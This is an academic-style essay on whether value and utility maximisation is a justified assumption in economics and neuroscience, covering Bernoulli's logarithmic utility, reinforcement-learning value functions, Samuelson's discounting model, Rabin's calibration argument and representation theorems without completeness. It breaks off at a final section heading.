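# Is value maximisation a justified assumption in economics and neuroscience?

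## What does it mean to say that a person or a brain maximises value?

Value maximisation is the assumption that a person, an animal or a brain picks the available option that scores highest on some fixed function. Economists usually call the score utility, and much of their theory of shopping, saving and insurance rests on the assumption. Neuroscientists who study decisions more often call it value, and many look for brain activity that represents it. Critics in both fields argue that the assumption is attractive mainly because it makes the mathematics tractable, and that the evidence for it is weak. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the assumption means, because people use the same words for claims that range from almost uncontroversial to very ambitious.

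### What a gamble is worth

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The accepted rule valued a gamble at its average payout, here 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought that the poor man could sensibly sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Because the ticket's value depended on the person, he proposed averaging the utility of each outcome instead of the money. By utility he meant the benefit an outcome would bring to that person in his circumstances.

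To calculate with this idea, he assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. A man with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin will end with 50 or 150. His average wealth is still 100 ducats, but his average utility equals the utility of having $\sqrt{50 \times 150}$, or about 87, ducats for certain. Taking the fair bet is therefore as bad for him as losing about 13 ducats. For a man with 200 ducats, the same bet is as bad as losing only about 6.

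Bernoulli's test case was a puzzle from his cousin Nicolas, now known as the St. Petersburg game. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, doubling each time. Each possible ending adds half a ducat to the average payout, and there are infinitely many endings, so the average is infinite. Yet Nicolas remarked that any reasonable man would happily sell his place in the game for twenty ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about 3 ducats to someone who owns 10 and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had come up with the same idea some years earlier, but used a square root instead of a logarithm, which gave a price just under 3 ducats.

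### From choices to numbers

Bernoulli started with utility and used it to explain choice. Later economists started instead with a person's preferences and assigned each option a number, so that preferred options got higher numbers. The utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 300 describe a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2 and 3 do. For any finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when the preferences are complete (the person ranks any two options, possibly as equal) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). Saying that such a person "maximises utility" means only that her preferences form an order.

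Ordinal numbers, which give only the order of options, cannot be used to compare gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four options the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and beats the first.

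Averaging needs cardinal utility, in which the differences between the numbers matter as well as their order. The usual way to measure it is to ask about lotteries. The same entry gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. She then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and the odds are varied until she does not care which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so on a scale from 1 to 5 Bangkok would get 4. The numbers can't be used to compare how much she and another person like the cities, because the other person might give identical answers and yet dislike all three.

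This procedure takes for granted that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, that is, by the utilities of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability, added up:

$$EU = p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + \dots + p_nu(x_n)$$

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function $u$.

### Rewards that arrive over time

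Bernoulli's gambles pay out once, but in most behaviour each action changes what is available at the next step. To study such behaviour, neuroscientists have borrowed heavily from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn from the consequences of their actions. Its vocabulary only partly overlaps with that of economics.

Reward is the number an agent receives at one step for what happened there. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each situation (a "state", in the jargon). A value function gives the sum of future rewards that the agent can expect from a state or an action, usually with a discount: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Since future rewards depend on future actions, every policy has its own value function. The optimal value function,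 written $v^*$, gives the expected sum under the best possible behaviour, and it satisfies an equation that takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v^*(s')\,\bigr]$$

Each action $a$ available in state $s$ may lead to different combinations of immediate reward $r$ and next state $s'$. The action's value is the average, weighted by probability, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of $s$ is the value of the best action.

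Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 now, which ends the task, or get nothing now and collect 2 at the next step, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. After waiting, it can only collect the 2, so the waiting state has a value of 2. At the start, taking the reward is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ and waiting is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The optimal value of the starting state is the larger of these, 1.8, and the optimal policy is to wait. If the agent chose by tossing a fair coin, the value of the starting state would be only 1.4. If $\gamma$ were below 0.5, the optimal policy would be to take the 1.

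Even here, two quantities are called value, and Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), insist on distinguishing them. The first is the worth of a particular item when it arrives, which is 2 for the delayed reward. The second is the discounted sum of rewards expected from a course of action, which is 1.8 for waiting. Hayden and Niv use "economic value" to mean the first.

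Bellman's equation is easy to solve for a problem with a few states, since it gives one equation per state. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, too many for anyone to solve it exactly. Learning algorithms therefore estimate the value function, so an agent can always choose the action with the highest estimated value and still choose badly, because its estimates differ from $v^*$.

### Four claims

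With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate four things that people assert when they say that someone maximises value.

1. Consistent choice: the choices fit some fixed ranking of the options.
2. Expected-utility form: the choices among gambles fit a ranking by expected utility, for some fixed utility function.
3. Optimality for an independent goal: the choices are the best available for a goal that the modeller specified without looking at them, such as surviving the winter.
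4. Computed value: the brain works out the relevant quantity for each option and chooses by it.

Consistency is the weakest of these, but it still rules out some patterns of choice. Hayden and Niv describe a decision-maker whose rule of thumb reliably leads to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking fits these choices, so no utility function can represent them.

A person can have consistent preferences without maximising expected utility. A very cautious man, for example, might judge every gamble by its worst prize alone. His ranking has no gaps or cycles, and the worst prize can serve as an ordinal utility. But he is indifferent between nothing for certain and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of 10 ducats and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If he were ranking by expected utility, 10 ducats and nothing would have to have the same utility for him. They don't, because he prefers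 10 ducats to nothing when both are certain.

Maximising expected utility also doesn't guarantee success at any particular goal. Suppose that a small bird needs 10 units of food by dusk to live through the night. One patch always yields 8 units; another yields 12 or nothing, with equal chances. If the bird maximises expected utility and its utility is the square root of the food, it goes to the safe patch ($\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ against $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{12} \approx 1.7$). Its choices are consistent, but it dies, whereas the gamble would have given it an even chance of survival. A different utility function, worth 1 for 10 units or more and 0 for less, would favour the gamble. Optimality is the stronger claim because the goal determines the function, and the modeller may not change it after watching the bird. *The roots of rationality*, which sorts the meanings of "rational" by discipline,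 distinguishes E-rationality, after economics, for choices that satisfy the axioms of consistency regardless of the process behind them, from B-rationality, after biology, for behaviour that serves fitness.

An agent can also reach a goal without computing how good anything is. In the example above, an agent built with the single rule "wait" collects the 2 every time, which is optimal. But it doesn't represent the value 1.8 or compare it with 1, so it has a policy but no value function. An observer who saw only its choices could not tell it from an agent that had solved Bellman's equation.

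The claim of computed value is the strongest of the four if it means that the brain correctly computes the quantity its goal requires and acts on it. Neuroscientists often defend a looser claim, that the brain uses a common currency, which is a single internal scale for comparing unlike goods such as food and money. This can be true of someone who fails even the test of consistency. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, gives an example about hiring. Candidate A has the better personality, candidate B works harder, and people choose each about equally often. When a third candidate who closely resembles A is added, B keeps roughly the same share of the choices, while A's share falls by about half. On Sripada's account, these choices break the consistency conditions of expected utility theory, yet a mechanism built on value can produce them. In his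 model, attention wanders between personality and hard work, and candidates gain value while attention is on the quality in which they are stronger, until one candidate's total crosses a threshold. B gains alone when attention is on hard work, but A shares the gains with the similar candidate when attention is on personality. So inconsistent choices do not by themselves refute the common currency, and evidence for a common currency would not show that choices are consistent.

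### As-if models and mechanistic models

Much of this stems from a difference in what models are for. Researchers use an as-if model to predict behaviour, without claiming that its quantities exist in the agent. Those who propose a mechanistic model claim that the agent represents the quantities and that they cause its choices.

One of Bernoulli's examples can be read as either an as-if model or a mechanistic one. Caius, a merchant in Petersburg, has goods worth 10,000 rubles coming by sea from Amsterdam. Five in a hundred ships sink on that route at that time of year, and insurance costs 800 rubles. With logarithmic utility, Caius should insure if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles and carry the risk himself if it is larger. Read as an as-if model, this predicts that poorer merchants will buy the policy and richer ones will not, and the model is not refuted if they all simply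 follow the custom of the trade. Read as a mechanistic model, it means that Caius, or some part of his brain, assigns a utility to each outcome, weights it by its probability, adds up the results, and compares the total with the utility of being insured. Something in his head should therefore vary with the total, and interfering with it should change what he buys.

Economists have mostly accepted the as-if reading, an attitude Hayden and Niv trace to Milton Friedman's 1953 comparison of the economic agent to a billiards player who makes excellent shots without knowing the geometry. In their view, neuroeconomics, the field that joins economic models to measurements of the brain, has generally assumed that the quantities really exist in the brain, and they dispute this assumption. Sripada, who defends the common currency, also distinguishes the two readings, saying that utility in economics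 reflects preferences while value in neuroscience is supposed to generate them. Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, finds that "utility" is used for a representation of preferences, for felt pleasure or satisfaction, and for a quantity that particular brain areas compute. A finding about any one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

### Convenience and evidence

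Researchers may also adopt a maximisation model either because it can be solved or because they have reason to think it describes what people or animals do. The discount factor is often convenient in the first way. If a task never ends and gives a reward of 1 at every step, the sum of rewards is infinite. The sum is also infinite for a policy that gets 2 at every step, so the sums don't show which policy is better. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the sums are 10 and 20, and the policies can be compared. This is a good reason to put a discount factor into a model, but not a reason to think that animals have one.

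Evidence supports a model when the model rules something out and observation agrees. A constant discount factor simplifies the algebra, but it also rules out some changes of preference. Suppose that someone prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 one step later. If we delay both rewards by thirty steps, the model multiplies both by the same $\gamma^{30}$, so she must still prefer 1 after thirty steps to 2 after thirty-one. An experimenter can ask her to choose, and if she switches to the larger reward, the assumption is false of her.

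A model that rules nothing out cannot be supported by evidence. Hayden and Niv see this danger in letting an option's value depend on what has just happened. If an apple can have one value after an orange and another without it, some assignment of values will fit any series of choices, and value explains nothing beyond what the recent history explains. Bernoulli's logarithm, however, makes predictions that could be wrong. Cramer worked from the winnings alone, so his square root gives everyone the same price for the St. Petersburg game, while with the logarithm the price rises with the player's wealth. Asking rich and poor people what they would pay could therefore provide evidence for one function over the other, which the logarithm's neat formula for the answer could not.

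## Was maximisation adopted because it is convenient?

Bernoulli picked a function that he could calculate with, and many economists after him did the same. Critics who conclude that convenience explains the whole assumption of maximisation seem to me about half right, as a matter of history. Convenience had much more influence on which function economists said people maximise than on the assumption that people maximise something, because that assumption by itself let economists derive predictions that might turn out false.

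### What economists gained

A firm might pay a tax of $t$ on each unit it makes and choose its output $x$ to maximise $R(x) - tx$, where $R(x)$ is its profit before the tax. At the best output, making slightly more or less cannot raise profit after tax, so $R'(x) = t$, which economists call the first-order condition. Profit after tax must also be at a peak rather than a trough, which normally means that $R''(x) < 0$. The first-order condition must still hold when the tax changes, so $R''(x)\,dx/dt = 1$, and $dx/dt$ must be negative. An economist can therefore predict that a higher tax lowers output while knowing almost nothing about $R$.

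A similar argument predicts how shoppers respond to prices. Suppose that bread becomes dearer and that someone gives a household just enough extra money to stay as well off as before. At the old prices $p$, the old basket $x$ was the cheapest way of being that well off, so it cost no more than the new basket $x'$ would have cost. At the new prices $p'$, the new basket is the cheapest. Adding the two inequalities gives

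$$(p'-p)\cdot(x'-x) \le 0$$

If only the price of bread rises, and the household gets just enough extra money to buy what it bought before, it will buy no more bread than before. Without the extra money this prediction can fail, because more expensive bread also makes the household poorer, and a very poor household may give up meat and eat more bread.

The American economist Paul Samuelson built much of his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) from arguments like these. He held that an assumption either restricts the data or is meaningless. Maximisation did well by this standard because it restricted the data even when nobody knew the function being maximised. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that the same standard left economists without an agreed language for any information about utility that choices don't reveal.

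Proofs about whole markets required further assumptions. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, some set of prices makes supply equal demand in every market at once. One of their conditions was that preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. Without convexity, such prices may not exist. Imagine an economy of one person, who owns a kilo of tea and a kilo of coffee but cares only about the larger of the two amounts she has. If one drink is cheaper, she wants more than two kilos of it. If the prices are equal, she wants exactly two kilos of one or the other. Only one kilo of each exists, so no prices make supply equal demand.

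In *Economica* in 1938, Samuelson could see no reason for an assumption closely related to convex preferences, except that it led to plausible-looking demand functions. But economists later found that many conclusions about markets don't depend heavily on convex preferences. If a second person with the same tastes and stocks joins the tea and coffee economy, then at equal prices one of them can take all the tea and the other all the coffee. Ross Starr proved in 1969 that large markets have approximate equilibria even when individual preferences are not convex, because the jumps in people's demand largely cancel out.

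### Samuelson's integral

Paul Samuelson, who invented the standard model of choice over time, warned readers against it. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's main aim in his 1937 article was to find a cardinal measure of utility, not to explain choice over time. Purchases at a single moment give only an ordinal measure, so he looked for a situation that would force people to compare differences in utility, and chose one in which they spread money over time.

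In his thought experiment, a person receives a sum of money at the start of a period, earns interest at a rate $r$ on whatever she hasn't yet spent, and chooses her spending $x(t)$ to maximise

$$J = \int_0^b U(x(t))\,e^{-\pi t}\,dt$$

Here $\pi$ is the rate at which she discounts future utility. Keeping it constant amounts to using a constant discount factor. The first-order condition is

$$U'(x(t)) = \lambda e^{(\pi - r)t}$$

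where $\lambda$ is a constant that depends on how much money she started with. An observer who knows $r$ and $\pi$ can watch her spend and work backwards to $U$. Suppose that $r$ is 5 per cent and $\pi$ is 3 per cent. Then the utility of an extra unit of spending must fall by 2 per cent a year. If her spending grows by 2 per cent a year, $U'$ is proportional to $1/x$, and $U$ is Bernoulli's logarithm. If her spending grows by only 1 per cent a year, $U'$ is proportional to $1/x^2$, so extra money loses its appeal faster as she spends more.

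Samuelson then told his readers that the analysis had serious limitations. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises an integral of this form, since the integral makes satisfaction at each instant depend only on consumption at that instant. He was objecting to the form of the integral, so it would be a mistake to quote him as calling maximisation in general arbitrary. He had also made $\pi$ constant "for simplicity" and "in the first instance", and Fievet remarks that the reader may never find a later analysis in which it varies. Samuelson also denied that the analysis had any connection with welfare.

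Economists adopted Samuelson's model almost at once. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, not to research showing that it was true. Earlier writers had described a mixture of motives. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae wrote about the wish to leave something to one's family, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure close at hand. Samuelson's model combined all of these into a single parameter, $\pi$.

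In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from a set of axioms, which made it look more respectable, but he didn't think the axioms were especially realistic either. One of them implies that whether someone prefers Italian or Thai food tonight cannot depend on what she ate last night. Samuelson himself had pointed out in 1952 that yesterday's wine may affect today's choice between wine and milk. Frederick and colleagues report that when researchers eventually tested the model, virtually every assumption failed in at least some situations. Estimates of the discount rate also varied enormously between studies, as one might expect if $\pi$ combines several different things. This model does seem to have been adopted because it was convenient.

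### From a small bet to an absurd one

Economists usually explain caution about gambles as Bernoulli did, with a concave utility function of total wealth, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Such functions are easy to work with, but in 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that they also have a strange consequence. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$110 at any level of wealth, which many people would find reasonable. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing \$1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

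To see why, let $w$ be her present wealth and $D$ the utility of the last \$100 of it, that is, $D = u(w) - u(w-100)$. Since she refuses the small bet, a further \$110 is worth at most $D$ to her. Now suppose that she has won that \$110. She would still refuse the bet, so the next \$110 is worth no more than the \$100 just below it. Those \$100 are the top part of the \$110 she has just won, and by concavity they are worth at most 10/11 of it. The same reasoning applies again at every higher level of wealth, so each block of \$110 is worth at most 10/11 of the previous one. However much she wins, the total gain in utility is at most

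$$D\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = 11D$$

Losses work the other way. Divide the \$1,000 she might lose into ten blocks of \$100, starting from the top. The first is worth $D$. If she had already lost it, she would still refuse the small bet, so the second block is worth at least as much as the \$110 above it, and therefore at least $D$. The third block must be worth at least as much as the second block plus the bottom \$10 of the first. By concavity, that \$10 is worth at least a tenth of its block, so the third block is worth at least $1.1D$. Continuing down, each block is worth at least as much as the one above it plus a tenth of the one above that. In units of $D$, the minimum values are

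$$1,\ 1,\ 1.1,\ 1.2,\ 1.31,\ 1.43,\ 1.56,\ 1.70,\ 1.86,\ 2.03$$

which add up to about 14.2. She therefore stands to lose at least $14.2D$ and to gain at most $11D$, with equal chances, and no prize is large enough.

The effect of a mild dislike of a small bet compounds as she gets richer. Once she is \$22,000 richer, another \$110 is worth less than a hundred-millionth of $D$. Bernoulli's logarithm avoids this problem only because someone with logarithmic utility accepts the small bet whenever she owns more than \$1,100.

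The result holds even if we don't know what she would do at every level of wealth. Suppose she refuses the small bet only when her wealth is between \$900 below and \$11,000 above its present level, and that beyond this range every extra dollar is worth the same to her. By the same arithmetic, she must still turn down an even chance of losing \$1,000 or gaining \$4 million.

A better reply is that the axioms of expected utility allow outcomes to be changes in wealth instead of total wealth. In that case, refusing the bet when rich and refusing it when poor may both reflect the same small stretch of a single function, so the steps above can't be combined. Rabin suspected that the explanation was loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Someone who counts each dollar lost as two will refuse to risk \$100 for \$110, but will risk \$1,000 for \$2,100. Treating outcomes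 as changes in wealth keeps the axioms but gives up Bernoulli's idea that people care about their final wealth.

*Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to quite general alternatives to expected utility, so dropping expected utility does not by itself avoid the problem. So Rabin's result is evidence against a particular way of explaining caution about small bets, and much less clearly against the idea that people maximise something.

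### Do unrealistic assumptions matter?

Milton Friedman argued in a famous 1953 essay that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air, but it works badly for a feather. The air pressure is the same in both cases, so measuring it can't show where the formula works. The only way to find out is to test the formula.

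Friedman makes the same point about people with his example of a billiards player who shoots as if she had done the geometry. He thought firms likewise behave as if they maximised their expected returns, partly because those that stray too far from doing so go out of business, though this argument from competition needs evidence of its own.

The billiards player is a rather favourable example. We call her an expert because her shots go in, so the geometry is almost bound to predict them. It would predict a beginner's shots poorly. It might also fail for the expert on a slightly sloping table, where a player who really did the calculations could adjust at once, but one who had learned by practice would miss for a while. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a related objection using the example of a used car. A buyer can learn from a road test how the car performs on that road today, but looking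 under the bonnet helps her judge how it will perform elsewhere. Economists often want to predict what will happen under a new tax or law, so they have the same reason to examine how people actually make decisions.

Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, objected in 1963 that Friedman was wrong about which evidence is easier to get. It is hard to observe whether a firm's prices maximise its profits, because that requires knowing its costs and the demand it faces. It is much easier to find out whether its managers can do the necessary calculations. Simon proposed that an idealisation is acceptable when real conditions are close enough to the ideal ones for the conclusions to be approximately right. Friedman's example of the falling ball meets this standard, but to apply it, economists have to investigate how far their assumptions are from reality.

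Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the as-if reading more radically in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that economic models are about choices, not the brain, so no discovery about the brain can refute them. Economists can accept this and still take psychology into account. According to Pesendorfer in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, the standard approach includes extending choice theory to influences on preference that economists have often neglected.

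Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, put the case in a way that makes it easier to assess. Let $y$ be what someone buys, $x$ the things economists usually measure, such as prices and income, and $\omega$ everything else. If brain activity is $Z(x,\omega)$, then

$$y = Y(Z(x,\omega),\,x,\,\omega) = f(x,\omega)$$

A neuroscientist wants to know $Z$ and $Y$, while an economist studying a sales tax wants to know how purchases vary with $x$ and can treat $\omega$ as noise. She needs to choose between two theories of the brain only if they imply different purchases, and then she can hope to choose by looking at purchases. But as Bernheim also says, the data she needs are sometimes unavailable and rarely come from ideal conditions, and in those cases evidence about the brain might help.

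New products are an obvious case, because nobody has chosen them yet. Camerer gives this example in *The case for mindful economics*, along with one about ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. About a dozen theories explain the basic finding, and he thinks brain data could help rule some out. In an experiment he ran with Ming Hsu and others, people who disliked ambiguity less had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. Extending that relationship to people with no activity there predicted a value of 0.85 for the parameter measuring attitude to ambiguity. Patients with damage to the region then made choices that gave 0.82. One close match is limited evidence, but it shows that brain data can yield a testable prediction about choice.

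Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because parts of its theory have content that no choice procedure could reveal.

Gul and Pesendorfer's defence also means that economists can keep the as-if reading, but neuroscientists can't use its successes to support the mechanistic one. If economic models don't describe the brain, then their success at predicting purchases is no reason to think that the brain computes utilities.

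Behavioural economists who criticise the standard model do not always offer a realistic alternative either. Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2010 that many behavioural models are also as-if models. For example, modellers typically account for loss aversion by keeping the utility function and adding a parameter for the extra weight on losses. In prospect theory, the best-known of these models, a person also has to transform every probability before multiplying and adding. Taken literally, this requires more calculation than maximising expected utility, so it is hardly a more realistic description of someone with limited time and attention. The extra parameters help a model fit the choices already collected, but Berg and Gigerenzer complained that researchers too seldom checked whether the model also predicted new choices better.

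### What tractability can justify

Some simplification is unavoidable. Physicists ignore friction to find out what gravity does, and an economist who included every influence on a purchase would probably learn nothing from the result. Fumagalli (2011), in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, argues that tractability and descriptive accuracy often conflict, and that better measurements of the brain are unlikely to change this. He concludes that economists are justified, for now, in keeping their own methods of modelling decisions. This seems a reasonable defence of using simple models, but it doesn't support the particular simplifications in them, such as constant discount rates or the quadratic costs often used in models of movement.

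We can test how much a conclusion depends on a convenient assumption by changing the assumption. In large markets, an approximate equilibrium exists even without convex preferences. By contrast, the result of Samuelson's method of measuring utility depends heavily on the assumed discount rate. In the example above, with interest at 5 per cent and spending growing by 1 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent made $U'$ proportional to $1/x^2$. If the true rate is 4 per cent, $U'$ is proportional to $1/x$, so an error of one percentage point changes the shape of the utility function, which the method was meant to measure.

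Sometimes the conclusion depends entirely on the convenient assumption. With a constant discount factor, a person will want to keep to her plans as long as she learns nothing new. Suppose instead that she multiplies all future utilities by 0.7, with no other discounting. Economists often use a model like this because it is almost as easy to solve. On Sunday she considers a task that will cost her 6 units of utility on Monday and bring her 8 on Tuesday. It is worth $0.7 \times (-6 + 8) = 1.4$, so she plans to do it. On Monday the cost is immediate and no longer discounted, so the task is worth $-6 + 0.7 \times 8 = -0.4$, and she puts it off. An economist who used the constant factor to argue that workers don't need compulsory pensions would have ruled out this kind of lapse by assumption.

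## Do the axioms of rational choice justify it?

Because a convenient model may not describe anyone, many economists and philosophers defend maximisation by starting from a few axioms, which are rules that a sensible person's preferences seem bound to obey. They then prove that some utility function describes the preferences of anyone who obeys these axioms. This result is called a representation theorem. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, these theorems provide the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility, because their axioms are minimal and intuitively plausible. Some of the axioms fit that description, but others are included mainly to make the proofs work, and philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person has to obey those.

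### When a ranking has no utility function

Anyone whose preferences are complete and transitive has a utility function if there are finitely many options, but not always if there are infinitely many. In 1954 Gérard Debreu proved that such preferences over baskets of goods have a continuous utility function if they are also continuous, meaning that small enough changes to two baskets never reverse a strict preference between them.

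Without continuity, even complete and transitive preferences may have no utility function. For example, a man might always pick the basket with more bread, and look at the wine only if the amounts of bread are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way. If he had a utility function, adding a litre of wine to any given amount of bread would raise his utility from one number to a higher one, with a gap between the two. Gaps for different amounts of bread couldn't overlap, because he always prefers more bread. Every gap contains a fraction, so each amount of bread would have its own fraction. But the amount of bread can be any positive real number, and there are more of those than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

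Varma (1989) complained in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* that finance textbooks treated completeness and transitivity as sufficient for a utility function to exist, which is false even when there is only one good.

Debreu's continuity axiom serves a mathematical purpose and is fairly harmless in practice. If bread comes in whole grams and nobody can have as much as a million millilitres of wine, then a million times the grams of bread plus the millilitres of wine is a utility function for the man. An experimenter who observed a finite number of choices also could not show that someone's preferences were discontinuous.

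### How the axioms produce a scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 rests on four axioms about a person's preferences among lotteries. Two are completeness and transitivity, and the other two are:

- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance $p$ of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

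We can assign utilities to amounts of money the same way we did for Bangkok. If we set the utility of \$0 to 0 and the utility of \$100 to 1, and a woman is indifferent between \$50 for sure and a 0.6 chance of \$100, then $u(50) = 0.6$.

Now she has to choose between a 90 per cent chance of \$50 and a 50 per cent chance of \$100. Independence lets us replace the \$50 with the 60 per cent chance of \$100 that she likes equally well. The first option is therefore as good to her as a $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, or 54 per cent, chance of \$100. So she must prefer it to the second, although it pays only \$45 on average and the second pays \$50. Her expected utility for any lottery is the chance of \$100 that she finds equally good. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists, completeness that she can make the comparisons, and transitivity that they are consistent.

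The utilities are derived from her preferences, so they can't explain those preferences. If she ranked lotteries by the square of their expected utility, she would make exactly the same choices. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think anything in her head multiplies utilities by probabilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived them from preferences. Someone who would rather win \$100 if it rains than if a fair coin lands heads treats rain as more likely than not. Given enough such preferences and some further axioms, Savage could assign the person a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome.

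### Which axioms does a rational person need?

Of the axioms, transitivity and independence have the best claim to be requirements of rationality. Independence requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery between X and Z to a lottery with the same odds between Y and Z. This is reasonable because a lottery never delivers two of its prizes together. If Z comes up, it makes no difference whether the other prize was X or Y, and if Z doesn't come up, she gets X, which she prefers. The same rule would be strange for real mixtures, whose ingredients are combined. As McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) remark in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, few people's preferences obey it when the options are different proportions of coffee, milk and sugar.

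Continuity is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra candy bar. Gustafsson objects that this person would pay some fixed sum to remove a risk of one in a billion or one in a trillion, so a trader could collect the money while giving up almost nothing. He concedes that this may be less clearly irrational than paying for nothing. As with bread and wine, no finite number of choices could show that a person would refuse every risk.

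Completeness has had doubters from the start. McCarthy and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern found it "very dubious" that treating the axiom as valid was appropriate or even convenient. Robert Aumann considered all the axioms implausible as descriptions of people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

One way to save completeness is to define preference as choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness then holds automatically, as long as a person has to choose something. But this can make preferences intransitive. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A woman may have no preference between them, and still have none when we add a dollar to the egg. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer the egg with the dollar. Philosophers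 call this a preferential gap. An economist who insists that she is indifferent makes her preferences complete but not transitive, because the egg is then as good as the album, and the album as good as the egg with a dollar, although she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

### A set of utility functions

Much of the theory still holds without completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version in which a utility function still gives the higher number to whichever lottery a person prefers. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, because two lotteries may have different numbers even when the person has no preference between them.

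Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, recovered an exact description by using a set $U$ of utility functions instead of one:

$$X \succsim Y \iff EU_u(X) \ge EU_u(Y)\ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

The left-hand side means that X is at least as good as Y. Suppose that a woman takes \$50 for sure when the chance of winning \$100 is 0.5 or less, takes the gamble when it is 0.7 or more, and has no preference in between. Two functions, with $u(50) = 0.5$ and $u(50) = 0.7$, are enough to describe her preferences. A 90 per cent chance of \$50 is worth 0.45 under the first and 0.63 under the second. She prefers it to a 40 per cent chance of \$100, because both values exceed 0.4, but has no preference between it and an even chance of \$100, because only one exceeds 0.5.

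Such a model makes weaker predictions. It still implies that she won't take a lottery if both functions favour another one on offer, but often several lotteries remain, and the model doesn't determine which of them she will pick. A model with a larger set of functions rules out fewer choices.

Without completeness, the technical axioms also need more care. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, withdrew one of his theorems as originally stated and showed that it holds under a stronger continuity assumption. McCarthy and colleagues found that the usual continuity assumption guarantees a set of utility functions when there are finitely many prizes, but may fail to when there are infinitely many. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) shows that different continuity requirements allow different restrictions on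 the functions, for example that they are all bounded. It is hard to believe that a person's rationality depends on distinctions like these.

Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) went further in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*. They showed that independence and the trivial condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself are enough for some kind of expected-utility representation. Roughly, they describe a person by several groups of utility functions, and X is at least as good as Y for her when every function in at least one group ranks X at least as high as Y. Her preferences can have gaps and even cycles, much as a committee's can. So being able to describe a person with utility functions is weak evidence that she maximises anything.

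### Paying the dean

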